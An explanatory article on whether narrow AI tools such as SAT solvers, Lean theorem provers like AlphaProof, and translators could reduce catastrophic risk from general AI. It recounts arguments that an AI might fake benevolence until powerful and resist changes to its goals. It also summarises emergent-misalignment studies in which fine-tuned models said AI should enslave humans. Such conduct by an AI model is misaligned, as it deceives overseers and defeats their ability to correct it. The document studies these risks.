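# Narrow AI tools and catastrophic risk: can theorem provers and translators reduce the danger from general AI?

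## The 2011 question and the danger it was about

A narrow AI tool does one kind of task and has little ability outside it. Examples are machine translators and theorem provers, which search for proofs of mathematical statements. A general AI can learn or do most kinds of intellectual work. Some researchers believe a powerful general AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. If they are right, it matters whether better narrow tools would make that catastrophe less likely.

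On June 10, 2011, asr (2011) asked almost exactly that in *What would defuse unfriendly AI?*, posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many members worried about this danger. "Unfriendly AI" was the forum's term for a powerful general AI whose goals differ from ours in ways that would be disastrous. According to asr, most people there thought the soundest defence was a general AI with provably good goals. asr wanted to see some alternatives analysed, and suggested five technical advances.

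Two of the candidates concerned Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem to which many other problems reduce. Researchers might prove that even the best possible method for solving it is too slow to be practical, or they might find a fast one. Another candidate was high-quality automated theorem proving by software that modifies itself only in very narrow ways. asr also listed other special-purpose AI, such as software that translates as well as "bilingual but not-very-smart humans". The last candidate was a set of robust tools for proving security properties of complex programs, such as that a program cannot tamper with the operating system it runs on.

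Strong theorem provers and good machine translators now exist. Much of the best work in both fields comes from general AI systems built on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. As a result, asr's distinction between special-purpose and general software has become harder to apply.

### A powerful optimiser with slightly wrong goals

The fullest short statement of the danger from those years is *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), from the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and his colleagues worried that a very capable AI could be indifferent to people and might have other uses for the scarce resources they need to survive. They dismissed the idea that machines would rebel out of resentment.

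The argument is about agents, meaning systems that choose and take actions over time to pursue a goal. In the discussion beneath *What would defuse unfriendly AI?*, one commenter explained this with the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything whose behaviour we understand better by asking what goal it is heading for than by listing the short-term rules it follows. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was a stronger optimiser than Kasparov, but only at chess. Kasparov could have smashed its processor with a sledgehammer, and Deep Blue could not have stopped him. The difference is breadth, which Muehlhauser (2012) included in the definition of intelligence as an agent's capacity to optimise efficiently across many domains.

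The commenter argued that slightly wrong goals would be so bad because the world is not strongly optimised for any simple goal, so a very strong optimiser would change almost everything. The changes would be very good if the optimiser's goals closely matched ours, but very probably terrible if its goals differed even in small ways, with almost no outcomes in between. Intelligence would not correct the error, because nothing in logic or observation shows that filling the universe with paperclips is pointless. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any goal-seeking system will tend to protect its goals from alteration, protect itself from harm and acquire resources, whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky and colleagues further concluded that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

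The last ingredient was self-modification, which means a system changing its own code, goals or weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), as opposed to its makers changing them. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed that if a machine was smart enough to improve itself, each improvement would make it better at finding the next, producing an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that diminishing returns work against this, and that they did not know when any of it would happen. They still expected the process to be fast once it began, partly because there might by then be enough spare hardware to run many copies of the AI at high speed.

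Self-modification also explains why this circle cared so much about proof. An AI that rewrites itself might make a million changes to its code in a row, and each must leave its goals intact. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting those goals, the chance of corruption after a million changes would be about 63 percent. Testing can hardly establish an error rate much lower than one in a million per change, but a mathematical proof perhaps could. The institute used the name Friendly AI for a system with benevolent motives that stay stable as it improves itself.

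In October 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel disputed this argument in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (Goertzel, 2010). He restated it as the claim that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably improve very quickly, and that the resulting mind would probably be one of the vast majority of possible minds that have no room for human values. He agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejected the premises. A commenter on asr's post also doubted the argument, saying that machine intelligence, which was already entering phones and computers and learning what people like, would have a long record of cooperating with humans before it surpassed them.

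### Boolean satisfiability, and what a lower bound would do

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara may each come to a meeting. At least one of Ann and Ben must come. Ann comes only if Cara does. Ben and Cara cannot both come. In logical notation, the conditions are (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C). Three people give eight possible attendance lists, and checking all eight finds two that work, Ann with Cara or Ben alone. If we add that Ann and Ben must either both come or both stay away, no list works, and the conditions are unsatisfiable.

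Each extra person doubles the number of lists. Thirty people give about a billion, and three hundred give more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but checking any one list stays easy. A famous question in the theory of computation, whether P equals NP, concerns this gap between searching all the lists and checking one. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, describes P as the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than the length of the input raised to some fixed power. NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check that quickly. SAT is in NP, and every other problem in NP translates into it, so a fast general method for SAT would solve them all quickly and show that P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP. Nobody has settled the question in 55 years, according to Axios'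 *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026).

Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is a problem in NP, so a practical method for SAT would be a very strong theorem prover. As asr noted, it would also make nearly all of modern cryptography irrelevant. asr's example was a "quartic-time" method, whose running time grows with the fourth power of the input's length. An input of a million symbols would take about 10²⁴ steps, or about twelve days on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

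A lower bound is the opposite kind of result, a proof that no method can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. Somebody might hope for safety from such a proof, because if the problems that matter are provably hard, a superhuman AI faces the same limit as we do. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lays out the reasoning behind this hope. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes of problems, and anyone can solve only small cases of a hard problem. The best agent will therefore solve cases only slightly larger than its rivals can, so its advantage and its effect on the world will be slight.

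The writer Ramez Naam, whom the essay quotes, applied this to the intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is roughly 70 percent of the AI's own level, so the explosion would die out.

But a lower bound of this kind concerns only the worst case. It guarantees that some inputs of each size are hard, but those inputs may never come up in practice. Theorists regard SAT as intractable in general, yet modern solvers routinely handle industrial problems with millions of variables, as *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports. Engineers have used SAT solvers to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. The same sort of solver needs exponential time on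 random formulas. The likely reason, according to *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012), is that industrial formulas are a small and highly structured subset of all formulas.

An agent can also settle for a nearly optimal answer. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is as hard as SAT in the worst case. But *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 percent of the best possible length. Naam's calculation also assumes fixed computing power, but an AI could acquire more.

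Human brains have no fast method for SAT either. Aaronson writes that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect heuristics (rules of thumb) that are better than the imperfect ones evolution gave us. He has also called it a common misunderstanding that P≠NP would keep computers from replacing mathematicians. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, he writes that P≠NP suggests only that machines that had overtaken us would still lack a general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery, as we do.

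Keith Adams, an engineer who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, defends the opposite view. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), he argues that hard problems surround any computing system, and that people who want barriers around AI should build them out of such problems, as cryptographers do. Aaronson agrees that heuristics fail on problems designed to defeat them, and a good cipher might well hold against a very capable AI. But ciphers need problems that are hard on randomly chosen inputs, and a lower bound for SAT would establish only worst-case hardness, which is a weaker property. A cipher also protects only what lies behind the key. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of the American National Security Agency, which has often got at encrypted data by stealing keys or implanting hardware, without solving the hard problem. Adams does not claim to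 know how to turn cryptography into AI safety.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of P≠NP that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers like the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant can be computed efficiently with additions and multiplications. According to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n×n table with these operations takes at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some constant c. This lower bound is more than any fixed power of n and less than exponential.

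Both companies also published formal versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), though no full review by human mathematicians was public at the time. VP≠VNP does not imply P≠NP, so asr's lower bound for SAT is still unproven. A proof of that bound, if one is found, may well come from general AI systems, and it would not restrain them.

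### What the commenters said

The post drew 14 comments, and none argued that a prover or a translator would lower the risk. One commenter could not see how anything on the list would help "other than the last", the tools for proving security properties. The commenter thought even those would help only if whoever built the dangerous AI could be trusted to use them, and preferred not to depend on outsmarting something so much smarter than us.

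Another commenter thought that only showing strong AI to be unfeasible would reduce the danger enough to matter. An AI that had limited abilities and never improved itself could still watch millions of security cameras and control thousands of drones for a dictatorship. The reply was that dictators already have secret police but lack confidence that the army will obey. A third commenter objected that somebody else could still build a fully self-improving system, which would crush the limited one.

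### How a narrow tool might lower the risk

asr named the tools without saying how they would help, and the first commenter asked as much. There are at least five routes by which they might.

A theorem prover could speed up safety research. The Singularity Institute wanted designs for AI that keeps its goals however much it modifies itself, and much of that work is mathematics. If researchers could get proofs of their conjectures from a machine, they might understand such designs before anyone builds a dangerous system.

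The same prover could make ordinary software more secure through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification (a formal statement of what it should do) for all allowed inputs. If computers ran software verified this way, an AI with bad goals would have fewer ways to break out of the computer it runs on or into other people's.

A bolder idea is to prove things about the AI itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought it might be possible to guarantee what an agent is trying to do, even when nobody can guarantee what will happen. For example, inspecting Deep Blue might establish that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones, though not that it will beat Kasparov.

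Translation tools would have to reduce the danger indirectly, by helping people cooperate. The 2010 paper warned of an AI arms race in which the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win, and it listed better methods of international cooperation among the topics worth studying. Governments and laboratories that can read one another's documents and talk without interpreters might find it easier to agree on limits.

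Finally, narrow tools might take away the reason to build general AI. People want general AI because it could cure diseases, reduce the risk of nuclear war and give its owners a competitive advantage. If a collection of narrow tools provided enough of those benefits, fewer companies and governments would have a reason to take the risk.

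## What makes a system narrow

In *What would defuse unfriendly AI?*, asr described the tools as "special-purpose", not "self-aware", and "not self-modifying except in very narrow ways". These are three different properties. People who call a system narrow may mean any of them, or something else, and a safety argument that relies on one meaning can fail for a system that is narrow only in another.

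Whether a system is narrow depends on at least five properties: the task its makers offer it for, its training data, its abilities, whether it acts as an agent, and whether it changes itself. The physicist Anthony Aguirre similarly classifies systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. Self-awareness can be left out because there is no agreed test for it, and a strong optimiser with the wrong goals would be just as dangerous without it.

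### Five properties that come apart

Whoever sells a system decides what task it is for. A company can put a general chatbot behind a web page with one box for a text and another for its translation. The product looks narrow, but the model can still write code or discuss medicine. Companies also do the reverse and advertise a weak program as an assistant for everything.

A network trained from scratch on narrow data usually has narrow abilities. One that has seen only chess games, for example, cannot translate. But as *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) points out, developers typically make specialised models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing general model further on examples of one task. Even if those examples are very narrow, the model can keep much of what it learned before. A proof checker has very narrow abilities without any training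 data, because people write its code by hand.

A chess engine such as Deep Blue is an agent with a single narrow ability. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has broad abilities but is hardly an agent. It becomes one, without any change to the model, if somebody connects it to a browser and a mailbox and asks it to organise a conference. Agency therefore depends partly on what people connect a model to.

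Whether a system changes itself does not depend on whether it is an agent or how many jobs it can do. A spam filter that adjusts its weights whenever its user marks a message as junk changes itself, but it is not an agent and does only one job. Most chatbots can do far more, but their weights stay fixed until the company releases a new version.

The table lists these properties for six systems. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, searches for proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built.

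| System | Task on offer | Training data | Abilities | Agent? | Changes itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Checking formal proofs | None | Very narrow | No | No |
| Chess engine that learns by self-play | Playing chess | Its own games | Very narrow | Yes, within the game | Only during training |
| AlphaFold | Predicting protein shapes | Protein sequences and known shapes | Narrow | No | No |
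| AlphaProof | Proving statements in Lean | Code and mathematics | Narrow | Yes, within Lean | Yes, on hard problems |
| Translator fine-tuned from a language model | Translating | Broad text, then translations | Probably broad | No | No |
| General chatbot told only to translate | Translating | Broad text | Broad | Not unless somebody gives it tools | No |

The translator and the chatbot are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Fine-tuning a model to translate makes translation its usual response to any input, but may leave its other abilities intact. Instructing it to translate removes none of them. In early 2026, users found that the language-model mode of Google Translate sometimes answered questions in the text instead of translating them, according to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) and Android Central's *Google Translate’s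 latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot*.

AlphaProof is hard to classify because it is unclear whether the general models that helped to train it and worked alongside it count as part of the system. The network that looks for proofs is a narrow tool with 3 billion weights, and it can act only by proposing the next step of a proof. But it practised on formal statements that a fine-tuned version of Gemini, Google's general language model, had translated from about a million ordinary mathematics problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, the public version of Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

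### A prover that retrains itself on one problem

AlphaProof also has a procedure for problems that ordinary search does not solve. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove them and updates its weights using the successful attempts. This process took two to three days for each of the three Olympiad problems it solved.

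No person chooses the changes, so AlphaProof is modifying itself in the ordinary sense, even though DeepMind's engineers wrote the training program. If writing that program meant that the engineers were the ones changing the network, then an AI whose makers had written a program for unlimited self-improvement would not count as self-modifying either, yet that is the kind of system that worried the Singularity Institute.

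A better test is what stays fixed. Before and after the retraining, AlphaProof's goal is to find a proof, with a penalty of one point for each step. The network cannot edit the training program, because its only outputs are proof steps and an estimate of how hard the remaining proof is. Lean checks every finished proof, so a bad update may waste time but should not get a false proof accepted. Each run also starts from the main network, so changes do not build up from one run to the next.

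Within a run, AlphaProof has a small feedback loop in which a better prover can solve harder variants, which then provide better training. This is not enough for an intelligence explosion, because AlphaProof gets better only at proving statements, not at designing machines. So it seems fair to call it self-modifying in very narrow ways, as asr's wording allows. That description would no longer fit if the system could rewrite its own reward or training program, or if it kept its gains and used them to improve how it learns.

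### Can engineers make a strong system narrow?

Michaud and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked when people can build strong systems with narrow abilities. They thought such systems might have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to understand and verify. They also noted that the most competent systems in any field today are general.

The first experiment tested whether a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data. Each example was a row of ones and zeros, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. A few extra digits at the start indicated which positions to count. Each of four simple tasks used its own four positions, and a combined task used all sixteen.

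When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of all five tasks, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it within that number. The simple tasks probably help because the network can build on their results. If it can already compute that the four groups contain an odd, odd, even and odd number of ones, it only has to combine those four results to find that the total is odd. Without the simple examples, it has to learn the rule for all sixteen positions at once.

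This may partly explain why general models do so well at specialised work. But Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong the effect is elsewhere. They point out that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

If broad training turns out to be necessary, engineers could train a general network first and then remove the parts they do not want, which is called pruning. Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of odd-or-even tasks and tried to keep only one. They deleted the neurons that mattered least for the family they wanted, then retrained the network briefly on that family. The unwanted skill often partly survived as well. How much survived varied greatly between networks that differed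 only in size or random starting point.

A cleaner result came from training the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty for using many neurons, before pruning it. Attempts to recover the unwanted skill then failed, however much or little of the network had been pruned.

The researchers then tried more natural tasks, including recognising handwritten even digits. They started with a network that recognised all ten digits with 98.7 percent accuracy. They compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one's outputs. Pruning needed fewer examples to reach 97 percent accuracy at a given size. Only aggressive pruning could reliably reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons in the network's inner layers.

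The other task was predicting Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, and retrained it on Python. For a given amount of data, this again seemed to work better than distillation or training a new model from scratch. But deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that appeared least useful for Python. The model did not seem to have a separate set of Python neurons that an engineer could keep while discarding the rest.

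Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit networks or language models outside the tasks they were meant to keep, so their results don't show what pruning removed, which matters most for safety. A pruned Python model might still contain knowledge that its makers wanted to remove. The study also used a simple pruning method, so better methods may separate skills more cleanly.

How narrow a capable system can be may depend on how general ability works. If a general model is a large collection of separate mechanisms for separate tasks, engineers should in principle be able to extract the few they need. If its abilities come from one unified method of thinking, it may be hard to make a narrow system that is as strong as a general one.

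### Narrow training can have broad effects

Fine-tuning on one task can also change how a model behaves on many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of similar new requests.

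The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o graded the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. About 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its makers had not intended. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an unwanted husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50 percent with GPT-4.1, a newer model, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

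In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad change either. The team hypothesizes that the apparent intention behind the answers matters. An assistant that secretly gives its user dangerous code is behaving like a malicious character, and training may strengthen that character in general.

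Other research gives this some support. One group that Betley and colleagues cite found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the model, that became stronger after training on insecure code and was then active on unrelated questions. The group also found that at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure to produce the effect, and that a little further training on harmless examples greatly reduced it.

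Training on a narrow task can make a model misaligned even when the data looks harmless to a person. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on 14,927 number sequences written by a GPT-4o that they had told to be evil. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, especially when the format of a question resembled the training data. Those sequences included numbers with ugly associations, such as 666, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that sequences from a misaligned model could still pass on its misalignment after researchers filtered out such numbers.

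Researchers dispute how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it much more brittle than earlier work had suggested. Most of the almost immediate cure that a few good examples seemed to produce in a misaligned model came from a difference in answer length. After correcting for length, the researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. The measured rates of misalignment are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that they change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

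It may still be hard to teach a model a narrow skill without changing its other behavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a model that learned its narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and they found no strong example. They also found that the misalignment was uneven. A model might behave badly on some questions and normally on others, so the problem would be easy to miss in a short test.

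None of these experiments produced a model that pursued a plan against people. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and without a goal, and they warn that their questions may not predict practical harm. But the results are a reason not to assume that narrow training examples will change a model only narrowly. AlphaProof's retraining looks safe mainly because the network can output only proof steps. Retraining a general model with internet access in the same way would need much more care.

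### Which property each safety argument needs

One argument for narrow tools is about honest mistakes. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model with "bounded competence", which refuses questions outside its field, is safer than one that answers everything. The expected harm from a question is the sum, over all fields, of P × ε × H, where P is the chance that the question belongs to the field, ε is the model's error rate in that field, and H is the harm from an error.

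Suppose one in a hundred questions to a translation service is about the dose of a drug, the model gets a tenth of those wrong, and each error does $1,000 of damage. Drug questions then add 0.01 × 0.1 × $1,000, or $1, to the expected harm per question. Refusing them removes that harm, if refusing does no harm itself. To get this benefit, the model must have narrow abilities, or at least reliably recognise the limits of its field, so offering a model only for translation is not enough.

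The argument that a tool could not seize power depends on the tool either having narrow abilities or lacking agency. A chess engine is an agent, but it is harmless because it cannot plan for anything outside the game. A chatbot without tools is safer mainly because it can only answer, and a user can undo that protection by giving it tools. Narrow abilities are therefore the more robust protection. A tool's stated task and training data matter here only as evidence about its abilities, and they are weak evidence if the tool is a fine-tuned general model.

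An intelligence explosion can be ruled out only if a system does not change itself, or if its changes do not make it better at changing itself further. AlphaProof appears to meet this condition.

The arguments about proofs depend less on whether the prover is narrow. If a proof checker accepts a proof of a theorem or of a program's security, it does not matter whether a narrow tool or a general AI found the proof. The checker has to be trustworthy, and it is narrow in all five ways. A narrow prover is still less dangerous to run. Proving something about an AI itself is more demanding. The AI's behaviour must be limited enough for somebody to write down what counts as correct, and its weights must stay fixed, or the proof must cover every way they might change.

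Good translations can help governments cooperate whether or not the translator is a narrow system. But to replace general AI, tools must have narrow abilities, and people must be able to make them without building a general AI first. A general model helped to produce AlphaProof, and Michaud and colleagues got their best small Python models by pruning a general one. Chess engines and AlphaFold support the case for replacement better, because their makers did not need a general model to build them.

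## How theorem provers and proof checkers work

Lean divides the work of proving a theorem between a searcher and a checker. The searcher can be a person, a program such as AlphaProof or a general chatbot, and it may make any number of bad guesses. The checker, Lean's kernel, is a much smaller program that accepts or rejects the finished proof. In *Lean*, the notes of a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare a proof to a cryptographic certificate, which may be hard to produce but is easy to check.

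### What the kernel checks

If it is cold and raining, then it is raining and cold. Here is a general version of that theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. The letters p and q stand for any two propositions, h names the assumption that both are true, and the conclusion, "q and p", comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof.

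Lean treats each proposition as a type, which is a kind of object, and each proof of it as an object of that type. Many programming languages check types, for example to stop a programmer from multiplying a number by a name, and Lean's kernel applies the same sort of check to proofs. Here h is a proof of "p and q", so h.left is a proof of p and h.right is a proof of q. And.intro takes two proofs and returns a proof of both propositions, in the order given. The second line is therefore a proof of "q and p", which matches the first line, so the kernel accepts it. If h.right and h.left were swapped, the second line would be a proof of "p and q", and the kernel would reject it.

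People rarely write longer proofs in this form. They use tactics, which are commands such as "split this into cases" or "simplify". Lean runs each tactic as a program that builds part of the proof object. A tactic can have bugs, and a language model can choose tactics badly, but the kernel checks only the finished proof object.

The kernel also needs axioms, and ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes logically equivalent propositions equal, the second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects (such as 1/2 and 2/4) as the same object, and the third lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and the file will still compile with a warning. Readers can check for such gaps with a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, because the gap appears there as an extra axiom.

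Freer and Subramanian put the official kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. Mathlib, the mathematics library Lean users share, has more than two million lines.

### How AlphaProof searches and learns

Gemini probably mistranslated some of the problems that AlphaProof practised on, but that does little harm in training. A mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, and AlphaProof can learn from proving or disproving it.

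Suppose the goal is to prove that n(n+1) is even for every whole number n. The network proposes several tactics, and Lean tries each one. One tactic splits the goal into two easier ones, for even n and for odd n. Another starts an induction, which also leaves two goals: to prove the claim for 0, and to prove that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. A third tactic may not apply here, in which case Lean returns an error.

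AlphaProof stores the results as branches of a tree and chooses a goal to work on next. It favours tactics that the network rates highly and branches where the network predicts that the rest of the proof will be short. If a tactic splits a goal in two, AlphaProof has to prove both halves. Once no goals remain, the kernel checks the whole proof.

The network improves by reinforcement learning, which means training on the results of its own attempts. After AlphaProof finds a proof, training makes the tactics that worked more likely and corrects the network's estimates of how many steps were left. No person has to grade the attempts. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, describes the same method in several other provers, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2.

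The first problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows why training on variants of a hard problem might help AlphaProof. The task was to find all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. An easier variant could allow only whole-number values of α. Rounding then changes nothing, and the sum is α·n(n+1)/2. This is a multiple of n exactly when α(n+1)/2 is a whole number, which is true for every n only if α is even. The answer to the original problem is also the even whole numbers, so a prover that had solved the variant would mainly have to rule out non-whole values of α.

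AlphaProof solved this problem and two others at the 2024 Olympiad, including the sixth problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system for geometry, solved a fourth within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. But people had translated the problems into Lean for them, and AlphaProof took days, while the contestants had nine hours in total.

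### General models start writing proofs

At the 2025 Olympiad, a version of Gemini and a model from OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold and more than AlphaProof had scored the year before. Both were general models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. People graded the proofs, so they lacked the kernel's guarantee. Seed-Prover, which the Chinese company ByteDance built for Lean, proved five of the same six problems formally.

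Systems built for formal proof were also improving quickly. According to the Adam Mickiewicz University notes, in April 2025 DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench, a collection of American undergraduate contest problems stated in Lean. In January 2026, Aleph-Prover solved 668 of 672.

During 2026, general language models also became able to write Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who thinks he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, says a colleague suggested in February that language models might now be able to put their research papers into Lean. Within a month they had done two. Another collaborator, who had never used Lean before March, has since produced several million lines of it. In a talk on March 30, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura reported that a general-purpose AI with no special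 training in theorem proving had rewritten a compression program in Lean and proved it correct (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*).

In September, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the timeline of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The Lean version took about 13 million lines of code.

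OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45 percent came with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses them in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean's kernel would catch. This is weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. Even if the code made no difference, three independent retractions would all fall among the papers without it about one time in six.

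### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but nothing in Lean checks whether that statement matches what its author meant. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

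People would notice that error when nobody could find a proof. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is worse. The Adam Mickiewicz University notes include a theorem that if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd. The kernel accepts a proof because no prime equals 4, which leaves no cases to check. A reader can spot the problem in a one-line statement like this, but it is harder to spot when a statement depends on thousands of lines.

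A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Buzzard, the theorem's statement depends on definitions in around 5,600 lines of AI-written code. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, such as leaving a group off the list, but not against mistakes that would make it too easy to prove.

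Sometimes the formal theorem is clearly not the one advertised. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, and for around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily assume that the kernel has checked the main theorem.

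The dispute over OpenAI's Yang–Mills announcement is about what a proved theorem establishes. Yang–Mills theories are the equations behind much of particle physics, including the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that their quantum versions exist as rigorous mathematics and have a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, and of completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. It said the work included the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which it described as part of the prize problem. A group of physicists later released Lean code for the Yang–Mills result and their own assessment of it.

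Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected that this was the kind of existence proof that the official description of the problem specifically excludes. Mathematicians can approximate a quantum theory on finer and finer grids of points. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of these approximations approaches a limit, but it reveals little about that limit. Similarly, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that closes in on some number, but this fact alone isn't enough to work out which number. Under the official description, an argument of this kind is acceptable only if the author also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap, and Woit wrote that OpenAI had not done so.

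OpenAI's announcement claimed only part of the prize problem, but if Woit is right, the result does not count even as that part. He also complained that the physicists had released nothing about quantum chromodynamics or the Standard Model. Their repository has categories for quantum chromodynamics and a larger theory, so they may publish more. Woit's objection does not depend on any error in the Lean proof, so a better checker could not settle it.

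### When the checker is wrong

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons why having one program check another's work is not circular. A language model is statistical, while a kernel applies fixed rules literally. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Kernels do still have bugs, and a bug can make a checker unsound, meaning that it can accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof is enough to make the checker unreliable, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

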